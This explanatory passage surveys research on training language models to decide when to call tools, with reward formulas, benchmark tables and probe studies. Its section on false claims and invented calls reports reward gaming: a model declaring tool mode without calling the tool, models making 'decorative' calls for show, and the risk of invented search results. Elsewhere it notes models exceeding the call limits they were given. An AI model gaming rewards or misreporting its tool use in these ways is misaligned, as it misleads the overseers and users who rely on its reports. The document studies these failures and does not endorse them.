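| Model | Weights | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer with calls switched off | 6.7 billion | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 6.7 billion | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, beat GPT-3, a model 25 times its size, on math problems. GPT-3 did better on three sets of general-knowledge questions, even though Toolformer could search Wikipedia.

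These results are weaker evidence about whether the model learned when to call. Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9 percent of the arithmetic problems, partly because Schick and colleagues let it start a call whenever the token that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens. Under the ordinary rule, which requires that token to be the most likely, it made calls on 40.3 percent of one set of incomplete factual statements and 8.5 percent of a set of web questions. The looser rule raised those shares to 98.1 and 100 percent.

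Toolformer chose better when to call under the ordinary rule. It got 44.3 percent right on the factual statements it chose to complete from memory, compared with 34.9 percent across the whole set with no calls, so it had some ability to pick out the statements it could complete without a call. However, it called far too rarely. The looser rule raised accuracy on the web questions from 19.3 to 26.3 percent, but Toolformer lost its ability to choose when to call.

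Schick and colleagues name several limits of Toolformer. It can't use one tool's result as input to another, because the program generated the calls for each tool separately. It can't refine a search or browse through the results. Its decision to call often depends on the exact wording of the input. The method also wastes data, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. And it ignores how much computation a call takes, so calls to slow and fast tools must improve the model's predictions by the same amount.

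### Copying recorded examples

Developers can also collect transcripts in which a person or a model uses tools well, and train a model to predict them token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it is a good way to teach the format of a call. It's less good at teaching restraint, for a reason that shows up in the loss. Suppose that in similar situations a share *q* of the transcripts contain a call, and the model gives the call a probability *p*. The average loss for that decision is

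−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p = q. The model therefore learns how often the transcripts call. If they all do, *q* is 1, and training pushes the model to search for the capital of France as readily as for last week's election result. Toolformer's training pages each contained at least one call too, but most positions in them had none, so the model also got examples of carrying on without one.

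Keeping only successful transcripts doesn't teach a model to avoid unnecessary calls, because a transcript with a pointless search and a right answer still counts as successful. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own correct tool-use transcripts. Compared with the better of two prompts for the untrained model, accuracy rose from 31.1 to 33.7 percent on HotpotQA and from 27.1 to 32.6 percent on 2WikiMQA, two sets of questions that require combining facts from more than one article. Accuracy fell on two benchmarks outside the training data, from 56.2 to 51.3 percent on questions about financial reports and from 11.4 to 8.9 percent on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions.

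Kumar and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model successful patterns but not how to use tools selectively. This fits the argument above, though they don't report how many calls this model made. However, its answers to school arithmetic problems were about half as long as those of a model told to use tools every time, so it may have learned to skip some calls.

Training on another model's transcripts can also teach a model to make too many or too few calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* that the smallest number of calls that leads to a right answer depends on the model as well as the question. A model that copies a smaller one will search for facts it could supply itself, and a model that copies a larger one will skip searches it needs. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier project, SMART, that addressed this with a set of examples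 in which the model calls a tool only for knowledge it can't supply itself. Building such a set requires an estimate of what the model can answer without a tool, and that estimate goes out of date as training changes the model.

### Rewarding the final answer

With reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts which calls help. In 2025, three projects, Search-R1, ToRL and ReTool, applied it to tool use. Search-R1 trains models to use a search engine. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReTool as focused on learning when to call tools during reasoning. Search-R1 and ToRL use a reward based on the outcome, typically 1 or 0.

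The update is REINFORCE with refinements. One common version, GRPO, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts:

A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If six of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage A of about 0.58 and each wrong one gets about −1.73. Training then makes every token of a right attempt more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely. Another version, PPO, replaces the group average with a prediction from a trained critic, much like the second LSTM that Zaremba and Sutskever used.

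Tool results need special treatment here. Suppose an attempt consists of 60 tokens of reasoning and query, 500 tokens of search results, and 40 tokens of answer. If the update covered all 600, five sixths of it would teach the model to write text that the search engine had written. It would also have no basis in REINFORCE, because the network didn't choose the search results. Developers therefore mask them out:

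w ← w + η · A · Σₜ m(t) · ∂log p(t)/∂w

Here p(t) is the probability the model gave to token *t*, and the mask m(t) is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from a tool. The tool's results stay in the model's input, so the model still learns to use them. Kumar and colleagues report that performance drops by 25 percent when a model is trained without the mask. Such training might also encourage a model to make up search results instead of waiting for them.

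Training with an outcome reward works much better than training by imitation. Kumar and colleagues retrained Search-R1, which uses an outcome reward, on their own data with Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained model averaged 22.9 percent accuracy across HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue when prompted to search every time. Imitation gave 25.1 percent, and Search-R1 gave 31.5 percent with GRPO and 35.5 percent with PPO.

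Training can make a model call tools more or less often. As Search-R1 trained with PPO, it called on a growing share of the questions it could already answer alone, rising towards 84 to 88 percent. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), which trained a model to use tools for examining images, the average fell from 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 within about 300 steps. The paper interprets this drop as learned selectivity, but undercalling would also lower the average.

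The calculator example from the section on REINFORCE suggests why an outcome reward does so little to prevent useless calls. The expected push towards calling is proportional to the gain from the call, so when the gain is zero, the reward does not discourage the call. The model's behaviour on such questions probably depends on what it learned from other questions, since the same weights handle both. If most training questions need a search, it will tend to search on the rest too.

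Models can make many unnecessary tool calls. In *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a judge model examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long assistant tasks that need several tools. It judged that 68 percent of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

### Charging for calls

An obvious remedy is to make calls reduce the reward. Wang and colleagues did this in a method called OTC, which multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of calls *m*. In the PPO version the factor is

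cos(m · π / (2m + c))

The constant *c* sets how lenient the penalty for calls is. Because the factor multiplies the reward, a wrong answer earns no reward, however few calls the model made. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights to search, and math versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights to run code. They report up to 68.3 percent fewer calls with comparable accuracy.

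The right penalty for each call is hard to find. Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time from memory. One search doesn't help, but two in a row raise its accuracy to 90 percent.

| Calls | Chance of a right answer | Average reward, c = 10 | Average reward, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

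With the lenient penalty, the best policy is to search twice. With the strict one, the factor for two calls is 0.5, so the model gets more reward by answering from memory, and training lowers its accuracy from 90 to 60 percent. Accuracy would fall even if the training program worked perfectly, because the reward sets the wrong goal.

A model that has stopped calling may not start again, because comparing a group of attempts that contain no calls gives no information about whether calling would have helped. Ye and colleagues observed a collapse in calling when they used OTC to train a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights. After 300 steps, it made an average of 0.01 calls per attempt. Their models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights did not collapse.

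OTC's version for GRPO also risks discouraging useful searches when a guess happens to be right. It compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt at the same question, and it can lower that minimum as training goes on. Suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time when it guesses and 80 percent of the time when it searches. If four of eight attempts are guesses, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one guess is right. If one is, the minimum drops to zero calls and every successful search counts as wasteful.

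Other tests of OTC, from two papers that present rival methods, have had mixed results. Ye and colleagues found that on GAIA, OTC roughly halved the 4-billion-parameter model's calls and left its success rate about the same. On 2WikiMQA, which needs fewer searches, calls also fell by about half, from 3.09 to 1.51, but the success rate fell from 66 to 52 percent. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC also reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems.

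*ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables, added OTC's term to its own reward and found the opposite: calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on both test sets. Penalizing calls seems to do least harm when many of them are unnecessary.

### Charges that depend on the question

If the trouble is that one charge has to fit every question, the charge can vary. *CARE-PO* estimates before training how many calls each task needs and keeps that budget fixed. The reward for a right answer is then

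1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ · (1 − u))

where *u* is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the attempt never found. Repeated calls count twice. The constant γ sets how steep the charge is.

With a budget of four calls, γ = 1 and all the evidence found, a right answer scores 1 after four calls, 1.23 after two and 0.62 after eight. A right answer with no calls also scores 1, because all the evidence is missing, so a lucky guess doesn't outscore an efficient search. To guard further against collapse, Ye and colleagues add one recorded successful attempt to every group. They also label each prompt as low or high effort and train with a larger penalty for low effort, so users can choose between the two after training.

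The table shows success rates and average calls per question on GAIA. The OTC figures for the largest model come from before its collapse.

| Model | No further training | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
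| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

More than half of the reduction in calls for the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort came from attempts that had previously hit the 20-call limit, almost all of which had ended in wrong answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model getting stuck less often, rather than from better judgement about individual calls. CARE-PO also cut too many calls where there were fewer to cut. On 2WikiMQA, the same model's score at low effort fell from 75.8 to 63.2 percent.

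Other methods penalise calls differently. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only the calls beyond a limit, which it derives from a reference solution. If the model should make no calls, it earns the full reward for making none and no reward otherwise. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) varies the penalty with the difficulty of the question. It reports 7 to 10 percent better performance and 18 to 25 percent fewer calls than plain GRPO on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

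*AdaTooler-V* (2025) comes closest to measuring utility as the previous section defines it. For each training question about an image or video, its developers ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B eight times with tools and eight times without, and took the difference in accuracy. In training, calls earn a bonus on questions where tools helped and a penalty, which grows with the number of calls, on questions where they hurt. A model of another size may gain more or less from the same tool. Eight runs are also too few for a precise estimate. If a model is right half the time with or without tools, the measured difference will still vary by about 25 percentage points by chance.

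### Choosing a mode first

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, separate the decision to use a tool from the call itself. Their model, AutoTool, answers questions about images and can zoom in on part of one. It begins every answer with a marker that announces either tool mode or text mode. The reward is

R = accuracy + format + λ · tool term

In tool mode, the tool term is 1 if the model makes a valid zoom and answers correctly, and −0.5 if it zooms and answers incorrectly. In text mode, the term is 1 if the model answers correctly without zooming. The term is 0 in all other cases.

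At first the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, strongly preferred text mode, so it would have learned little about zooming. To prevent this, the training program adjusts λ according to the share F of attempts in tool mode:

λ(tool) = 1.2 + 0.5 − F

λ(text) = 1.2 − 0.5 + F

For example, if 80 percent of attempts use tool mode, λ is 0.9 for tool mode and 1.5 for text mode, which pushes the model back towards an even split. For the last 20 of the 80 training steps, λ is 1.2 for both modes, so it no longer pushes the model towards either one.

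On V*, a test of small details in large pictures, AutoTool raised accuracy from 69.1 to 90.1 percent. The same base model reached 85.3 percent when Ma and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on text alone, so most of the gain did not come from zooming. DeepEyes, a model that always zooms, reached 87.4 percent, so letting AutoTool choose added about 3 points over always zooming. AutoTool also took 25 to 45 percent less time than DeepEyes on the three benchmarks where Ma and colleagues timed both models. They give no call counts, but AutoTool used tool mode more on high-resolution pictures than on small ones with large objects, as one would want.

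The size of λ matters at the extremes. With a base value of 5 instead of 1.2, the bonus outweighed the task, the model collapsed into text mode, and accuracy on V* fell to 83.8 percent. With a base value of 0, the model often selected tool mode but then answered without making a valid call.

### Credit for each segment

Kumar and colleagues charge nothing for calls. Their method, CARL, rewards only a right final answer, but it divides the credit among the parts of an attempt. Each call gives two segments, one in which the model writes the call and one in which it extracts what it needs from the result. The final answer is a further segment. A critic, trained on the model's own attempts, estimates the probability V of a right final answer at each boundary, and the advantage of a segment is the change:

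A = V(after) − V(before)

For the last segment, the actual reward replaces V(after).

Suppose V is 0.3 at the start. A good search raises it to 0.7, a careless extraction lowers it to 0.4, and a wrong final answer takes it to 0. The segments get +0.4, −0.3 and −0.4, so training encourages the search even though the attempt failed. A plain outcome reward would have discouraged all three segments. On a question the model can already answer, V might be 0.95 before and after a search. The search gets no credit, and answering directly gets a little.

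TRACE, described earlier, also credits changes in the chance of success, but it takes them from a separate, fixed model, while CARL's critic estimates what the model in training can do. To prepare the critic, Kumar and colleagues had the base model attempt each question five times without tools, and counted the question as within the model's knowledge if at least one answer was right. They then trained the critic on 32,000 attempts at both kinds of question, half with tools and half without. Given one question of each kind, the trained critic for the 7-billion-parameter model would rank them correctly 93 percent of the time.

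The table compares methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The first column of figures shows average accuracy over HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue. The other columns split the benchmark questions by whether the model could answer them on its own.

| Method | Average accuracy | Calls a tool when it can't answer alone | Calls a tool when it can | Accuracy when it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to search every time | 22.9% | 100% | 100% | 72.4% |
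| Search-R1 with GRPO | 31.5% | 96.2% | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 35.5% | 95.4% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| CARL | 42.2% | 97.8% | 38.6% | 87.0% |

CARL roughly halved the calls that seemed unnecessary while keeping nearly all the others. On 2WikiMQA it averaged 1.21 calls per question, compared with 1.84 for Search-R1 with PPO. On MuSiQue, where almost every question needs several searches, the averages were close, at 3.28 for CARL and 3.48 for Search-R1. With Llama 3.1 8B, CARL scored 31.9 percent on the same three benchmarks, and the better version of Search-R1 scored 23.6 percent.

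The label "can answer alone" is too broad, because it applies to any question the model gets right at least once in five tries. A model with a 20 percent chance of being right on each try has a 67 percent chance of meeting that standard, but it should still search. Some of the calls in the fourth column were therefore useful. However, CARL's accuracy on these questions rose as it made fewer calls, so it can't have dropped many useful ones.

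CARL differs from Search-R1 in other ways, such as replacing each raw search result with a short extract that the model writes itself. This makes the mask unnecessary, since the model wrote all the remaining text. A more controlled test suggests that how credit is assigned matters. Kumar and colleagues kept the segments but also credited each one for everything that came after it, so all segments of a successful attempt got positive or zero credit. With the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 48.0 to 40.9 percent.

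The method requires extra preparation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, labelling questions, collecting attempts and training the critic took about 420 hours on one H100 graphics processor, slightly more than the main training run. Like the other methods that reward final answers, it also needs questions whose answers a program can check.

### False claims and invented calls

A model that learns to make fewer calls might start asserting things it should have looked up. Under an outcome reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining to answer. A penalty for calls lowers the expected reward of looking the answer up, and a large enough penalty makes guessing the best of the three options.

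In the most direct measurement, Kumar and colleagues took 200 questions that the base model had failed on all five tries without tools and counted the confident wrong answers.

| Policy | 7-billion model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, no tools | 62% | 68% |
| No further training, tools optional | 41% | 50% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 24% | 32% |
| CARL | 9% | 14% |

So a model can become more selective and make fewer false claims at the same time. It isn't clear what counts as confident, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. The base model had answered each of these questions wrongly five times, yet its figure is only 62 percent, so many wrong answers must not have been counted as confident. CARL also never penalizes calls, so the result doesn't show whether a penalty would increase the number of false claims.

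There is only indirect evidence on whether penalizing calls leads a model to make more false claims. OTC's success rate on 2WikiMQA fell from 66 to 52 percent as calls became rarer, but a success rate doesn't distinguish a false claim from an admission of ignorance. Ma and colleagues tested AutoTool on POPE, which detects models that report things that aren't there by asking whether an object is present in a picture. Accuracy was 88.9 percent, compared with 87.2 for the base model and 86.0 for DeepEyes. Here fewer calls went with slightly fewer errors, perhaps because a close-up of the wrong region can mislead a model.

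AutoTool's run with a base value of 0 is a clearer example of invented tool use, because the model's output declared tool mode but contained no valid call. These false declarations increased the reward for text mode by raising the count of tool-mode attempts. Rewarding calls can cause the reverse problem, in which the model makes calls only for show. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work that documented such "decorative" calls in models trained for long tasks. A reward based on the final answer detects neither problem, so a developer has to compare the tool use reported in the model's output with the harness's record of what it ran.

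## Do current models call tools when they should?

Current models both overcall and undercall tools. Most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models. The newest proprietary model in the five studies below is GPT-5.5. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so the error rates they report may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Free choice compared with forced calls

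Wu and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks in three ways: with no tool, with a call on every question, and with the choice left to the model. Six of the models were open, with 3 to 120 billion weights, and the seventh was GPT-5.5. In three tasks, the tool was a web search that returned up to five titles and snippets. In the other three, it was a calculator, used for example to square numbers of up to 40 digits.

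In one search task, the models described 500 subjects taken from real chat logs, and a judge model scored each description for factual accuracy. The table shows the average scores. The hindsight column is the score from picking the better option on every question after seeing both results. The random column, calculated from the other figures, estimates a model's score if it made the same number of searches on randomly chosen questions.

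| Model | No search | Search every time | Own choice | Questions searched | Same number at random | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
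| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Four of the seven models searched almost always or never, so only three made much of a choice. GPT-OSS-120B chose its searches well but made too few. Qwen3-30B-A3B did nearly as well as if it had searched every time, with little more than half the searches. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the hindsight policy, which searched 39 percent of the time, but did no better than if it had chosen at random when to search.

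Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably unavoidable, as in any comparison with hindsight. GPT-5.5 also ran at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, so picking the better of two answers raises the score even if searching doesn't help.

Search also made many good answers worse. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B scored at least 0.9 on 150 of the 500 descriptions. When it was required to search, 48 of those 150 (32 percent) dropped to a lower band. Of the other 350, 154 moved up a band and 8 moved down. Chance probably explains some of this, because answers picked for their very high scores tend to score lower on a second attempt, and weak ones tend to score higher. The judge model's reliability is also uncertain, because Wu and colleagues compared it with human judgements on only 100 items.

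A calculator can also lower accuracy if the model uses it badly. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 3B called the calculator on 97 percent of problems and got 2 percent right. Wu and colleagues kept only the model's earliest calls, on at most 20 percent of the problems, and used its unaided answers for the rest. This raised its accuracy to 14 percent.

They also asked the models, without mentioning any tool, whether they knew the answer or needed help. GPT-OSS-120B's calls mostly matched its replies, while GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after replying that it needed no help. When given a limit on the number of calls, models often exceeded it, and they didn't save their calls for the questions where a call would help most.

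### Easy tasks and requests for restraint

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents When2Tool, a test with 18 environments at three levels of difficulty. Six concern the size of a calculation, six concern knowledge, and six involve following many steps without error. An easy task might be to name the capital of France or give the output of a one-line program, while a hard one might be to answer a question about an invented place or give the output of a program that loops 20 times. Three of the environments require three calls in sequence, each depending on the one before.

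Sun and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights. Without tools, the models solved an average of 69 percent of the easy tasks, 54 percent of the medium ones and 16 percent of the hard ones.

When given tools but no instructions about when to use them, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, or nearly two per task. It could solve about three quarters of easy tasks alone. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the same tasks. Many of its calls were probably justified, because a small model can need help with tasks that most models find easy, and Qwen3-1.7B could solve only 37 percent of easy tasks alone.

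Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls by 0.55 per easy task, but also by 0.35 per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard tasks.

One would expect this if the instruction makes a model less likely to call the tool on any task, whether or not it needs the tool. Missed calls would then lower accuracy more on hard tasks, because the model rarely succeeds at those without the tool. Sun and colleagues write that the pattern holds across model sizes, but it doesn't hold for both model families. The same instruction lowered Qwen3-14B's average accuracy by 16 points and raised the two Llama models' average accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

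### Calls compared with measured knowledge

A stricter test is to measure how well a model answers each question alone, then check whether its tool calls match that ability. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) used maths problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from two years of the AIME competition. They had models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools and took the share of right answers as a measure of knowledge. They then gave the models a Python interpreter and counted the calls.

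The number of tool calls stayed roughly flat as a model's knowledge rose, whereas it would have fallen if the model called when it needed help. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it got right more than 90 percent of the time without tools. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems that they got right less than 20 percent of the time. The exact counts should be read with caution, because Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.56 calls per problem on easy school problems in another test in the same paper.

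That other test covers more of the leading models of late 2025. For each model, it splits the school problems by whether the model got them right without tools in at least four of eight attempts.

| Model | Simple problems: accuracy alone, then with the tool | Calls per problem | Hard problems: accuracy alone, then with the tool | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3%, 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2%, 17.0% | 0.20 |
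| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.0%, 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9%, 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0%, 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4%, 68.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3%, 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0%, 20.1% | 1.26 |

Zeng and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. Gemini 3 called it about as often on problems it could solve alone as on problems it couldn't. Access to the interpreter made its answers worse on the problems it could solve alone and much better on the others. GPT-5.2 rarely called the interpreter, even on problems it nearly always got wrong. Zeng and colleagues think answers get worse on simple problems because tool results add text that disrupts the model's reasoning. They tested only this tool and only mathematics, so their results don't show whether models treat search in the same way.

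Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. However, a model with good information about its limits could behave the same way if it called tools out of habit. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell these explanations apart.

### Predicting need from a model's internal values

While processing a question, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, known as hidden states. Sun and colleagues collected them at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict from them whether the model would fail without a tool. A linear probe is a simple formula with one weight for each number:

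p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here *h* is the list of hidden states, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the model needs a tool. The training data were 900 tasks that the model had already tried without tools. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes had AUROC scores between 0.89 and 0.96. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of tasks, one that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe would give the first a higher probability 89 to 96 percent of the time.

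Sun and colleagues' Probe-and-Prefill method uses *p* to choose how the model's answer starts. If *p* is below a threshold, the software starts the answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the answer with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. With a threshold of 0.5, calls fell by 38 percent on average and accuracy by 1.7 points, but results varied widely between models.

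| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

The average loss is small because one Llama model dropped nearly 10 points while the other gained 5. Both Llama models often did not follow the opening sentence, so their results depend less on the probe's predictions. For Qwen3-4B, using the probe worked better than asking the model whether it could solve the task alone. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4 percent with the probe and 87.1 percent with the model's answer.

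The method also worked on some ordinary search questions, though changing the prompt had much of the same effect. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, the multi-article set from the training section, Qwen3-4B normally made 802 searches and got 26.0 percent right. With the probe, it made 404 searches and got 28.8 percent right. When the prompt instead said that tool use was mandatory, it made 367 searches and again got 26.0 percent right, which is seven fewer correct answers than with the probe.

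Wu and colleagues' classifiers, which also use hidden states to predict whether a model needs a tool, gave modest gains in the description task. When search was limited to 40 percent of the subjects, choosing them by predicted need raised the six open models' scores by 0 to 0.05. But on GSM-Hard, the same approach lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43 because it made the model use the calculator more often.

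### Do models "already know" when they need a tool?

Sun and colleagues take the probe's success as evidence that models already know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. But a probe can predict need even if the model has no information about its own limits. Suppose the hidden states record how many digits a multiplication has, which the model needs to work on the problem anyway. The probe can learn from the 900 labelled tasks that this model usually fails above a certain length. It will then predict failure accurately, using information about the model's limits that comes from the labels.

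To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own results. At one setting, this probe gave 82.2 percent accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, nearly matching the original's 84.8 percent with 0.456. The original probe may do better because it uses information about the particular model, but it was also trained on 900 examples instead of 600, including medium-difficulty tasks, which the second probe's training left out. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface signs of difficulty as an explanation.

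Tests on unfamiliar tasks help a little to show what the probe detects. In one, the probe was trained on three of the five single-call environments in each category and worked nearly as well, but it was scored on all five, so the result mixes new environments with familiar ones. In a harder test, the When2Tool probe was applied without retraining to six sets of ordinary search questions, and its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. Digit counts and program lengths can't explain that result, so the probe must detect something more general, though it could still be a property of the question, such as an obscure name.

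In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on four Qwen3 and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The probes predicted the need for a tool better on arithmetic, where long expressions are visibly harder, than on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions whose wording gives few clues to their difficulty. That would be expected if the probes mostly detect how hard a question looks, but it could also mean that models represent gaps in their knowledge less clearly than the limits of their arithmetic.

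A more direct test would use a probe on one model's hidden states to predict another model's failures. If the probe predicted those failures as well as it predicted the first model's, it would be detecting general difficulty rather than the first model's particular limits. Cheng and colleagues found that different models fail on substantially different questions, so the test could distinguish these two possibilities.

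Even if a model could accurately predict when it needs help, that wouldn't establish whether a tool call would improve its answer. Wu and colleagues' classifiers for predicting whether a call would help did little better than the models' own decisions, and adding a description of the tool didn't consistently help. Llama 3.2 3B needed help on nearly all of GSM-Hard, but the calculator made its results worse. The evidence therefore indicates that hidden states can be used to predict when a model will fail alone, but are much less useful for predicting when a call will help. This is a narrower claim than the title of Sun and colleagues' paper.

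### From need to action

Cheng and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times without a tool, and counted the tool as needed for a question if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often each model called the tool when it was needed and when it wasn't.

| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | TruthfulQA, tool needed | TruthfulQA, not needed |
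|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the models called the tool more often when they needed it, but usually not by much. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which used the calculator less often on problems where it needed one. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions.

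These figures compare whether a call was needed with whether the model made one. They don't measure how often a model recognises a need and fails to act on it. They also use a strict definition of need, under which a single error in ten tries puts a question in the "needed" group. A model that is right 95 percent of the time on a question has a 40 percent chance of making at least one error in ten tries, but skipping the call on such a question is often reasonable.

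To find where the errors arise, Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's prediction as what the model recognized about its need for a tool. In most errors by the two models with 8 billion weights, the probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. They call this a knowing-doing gap. A second probe predicted whether the model was about to call a tool. Just before the model began to write, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated patterns in the late layers, so strengthening the signal of need would hardly have changed the signal for a call.

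That result may be less informative than it seems. The probe learned from labels of actual need, so its predictions should match need better than the model's calls do. And if calls barely depend on need, as the table shows, probes for need and for calls should rely on different patterns. The experiment shows that useful information about need was available and that the models made little use of it, but not that they had something like a belief about their limits and acted against it.

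Cheng and colleagues then forced each model to follow the need probe. For Qwen3-8B, the mismatch on arithmetic fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent. Most of that improvement doesn't require a probe, because the model needed the calculator on only 14.5 percent of the problems, and never calling it would have cut the mismatch to about that level. The probe helped more with Llama 3.1 8B, which needed the calculator on 41 percent of the problems. Its mismatch fell from 37.8 to 14.8 percent, which neither always calling nor never calling could have matched. The experiment did not measure whether the final answers improved.

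### Missing details and missing tools

Sometimes a model should ask the user for more information or say that it can't answer, instead of calling a tool. Ross and colleagues built When2Call from 3,652 questions that a model can't answer without a tool, so a direct answer from memory is always wrong. In 1,295 cases, the model has a suitable tool and should call it. In 1,062, the user has left out a detail that the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. In the other 1,295, the model should say that it can't answer, for example because the user wants grades but the model can only look up student records.

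| Model | Chose the right response | Chose a tool call when no tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.2% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.9% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1% | 57% |

Size made no difference within the Qwen family. The Llama models tended to call a tool whatever the situation, while the Qwen models rarely responded that they couldn't answer and instead guessed or requested more details.

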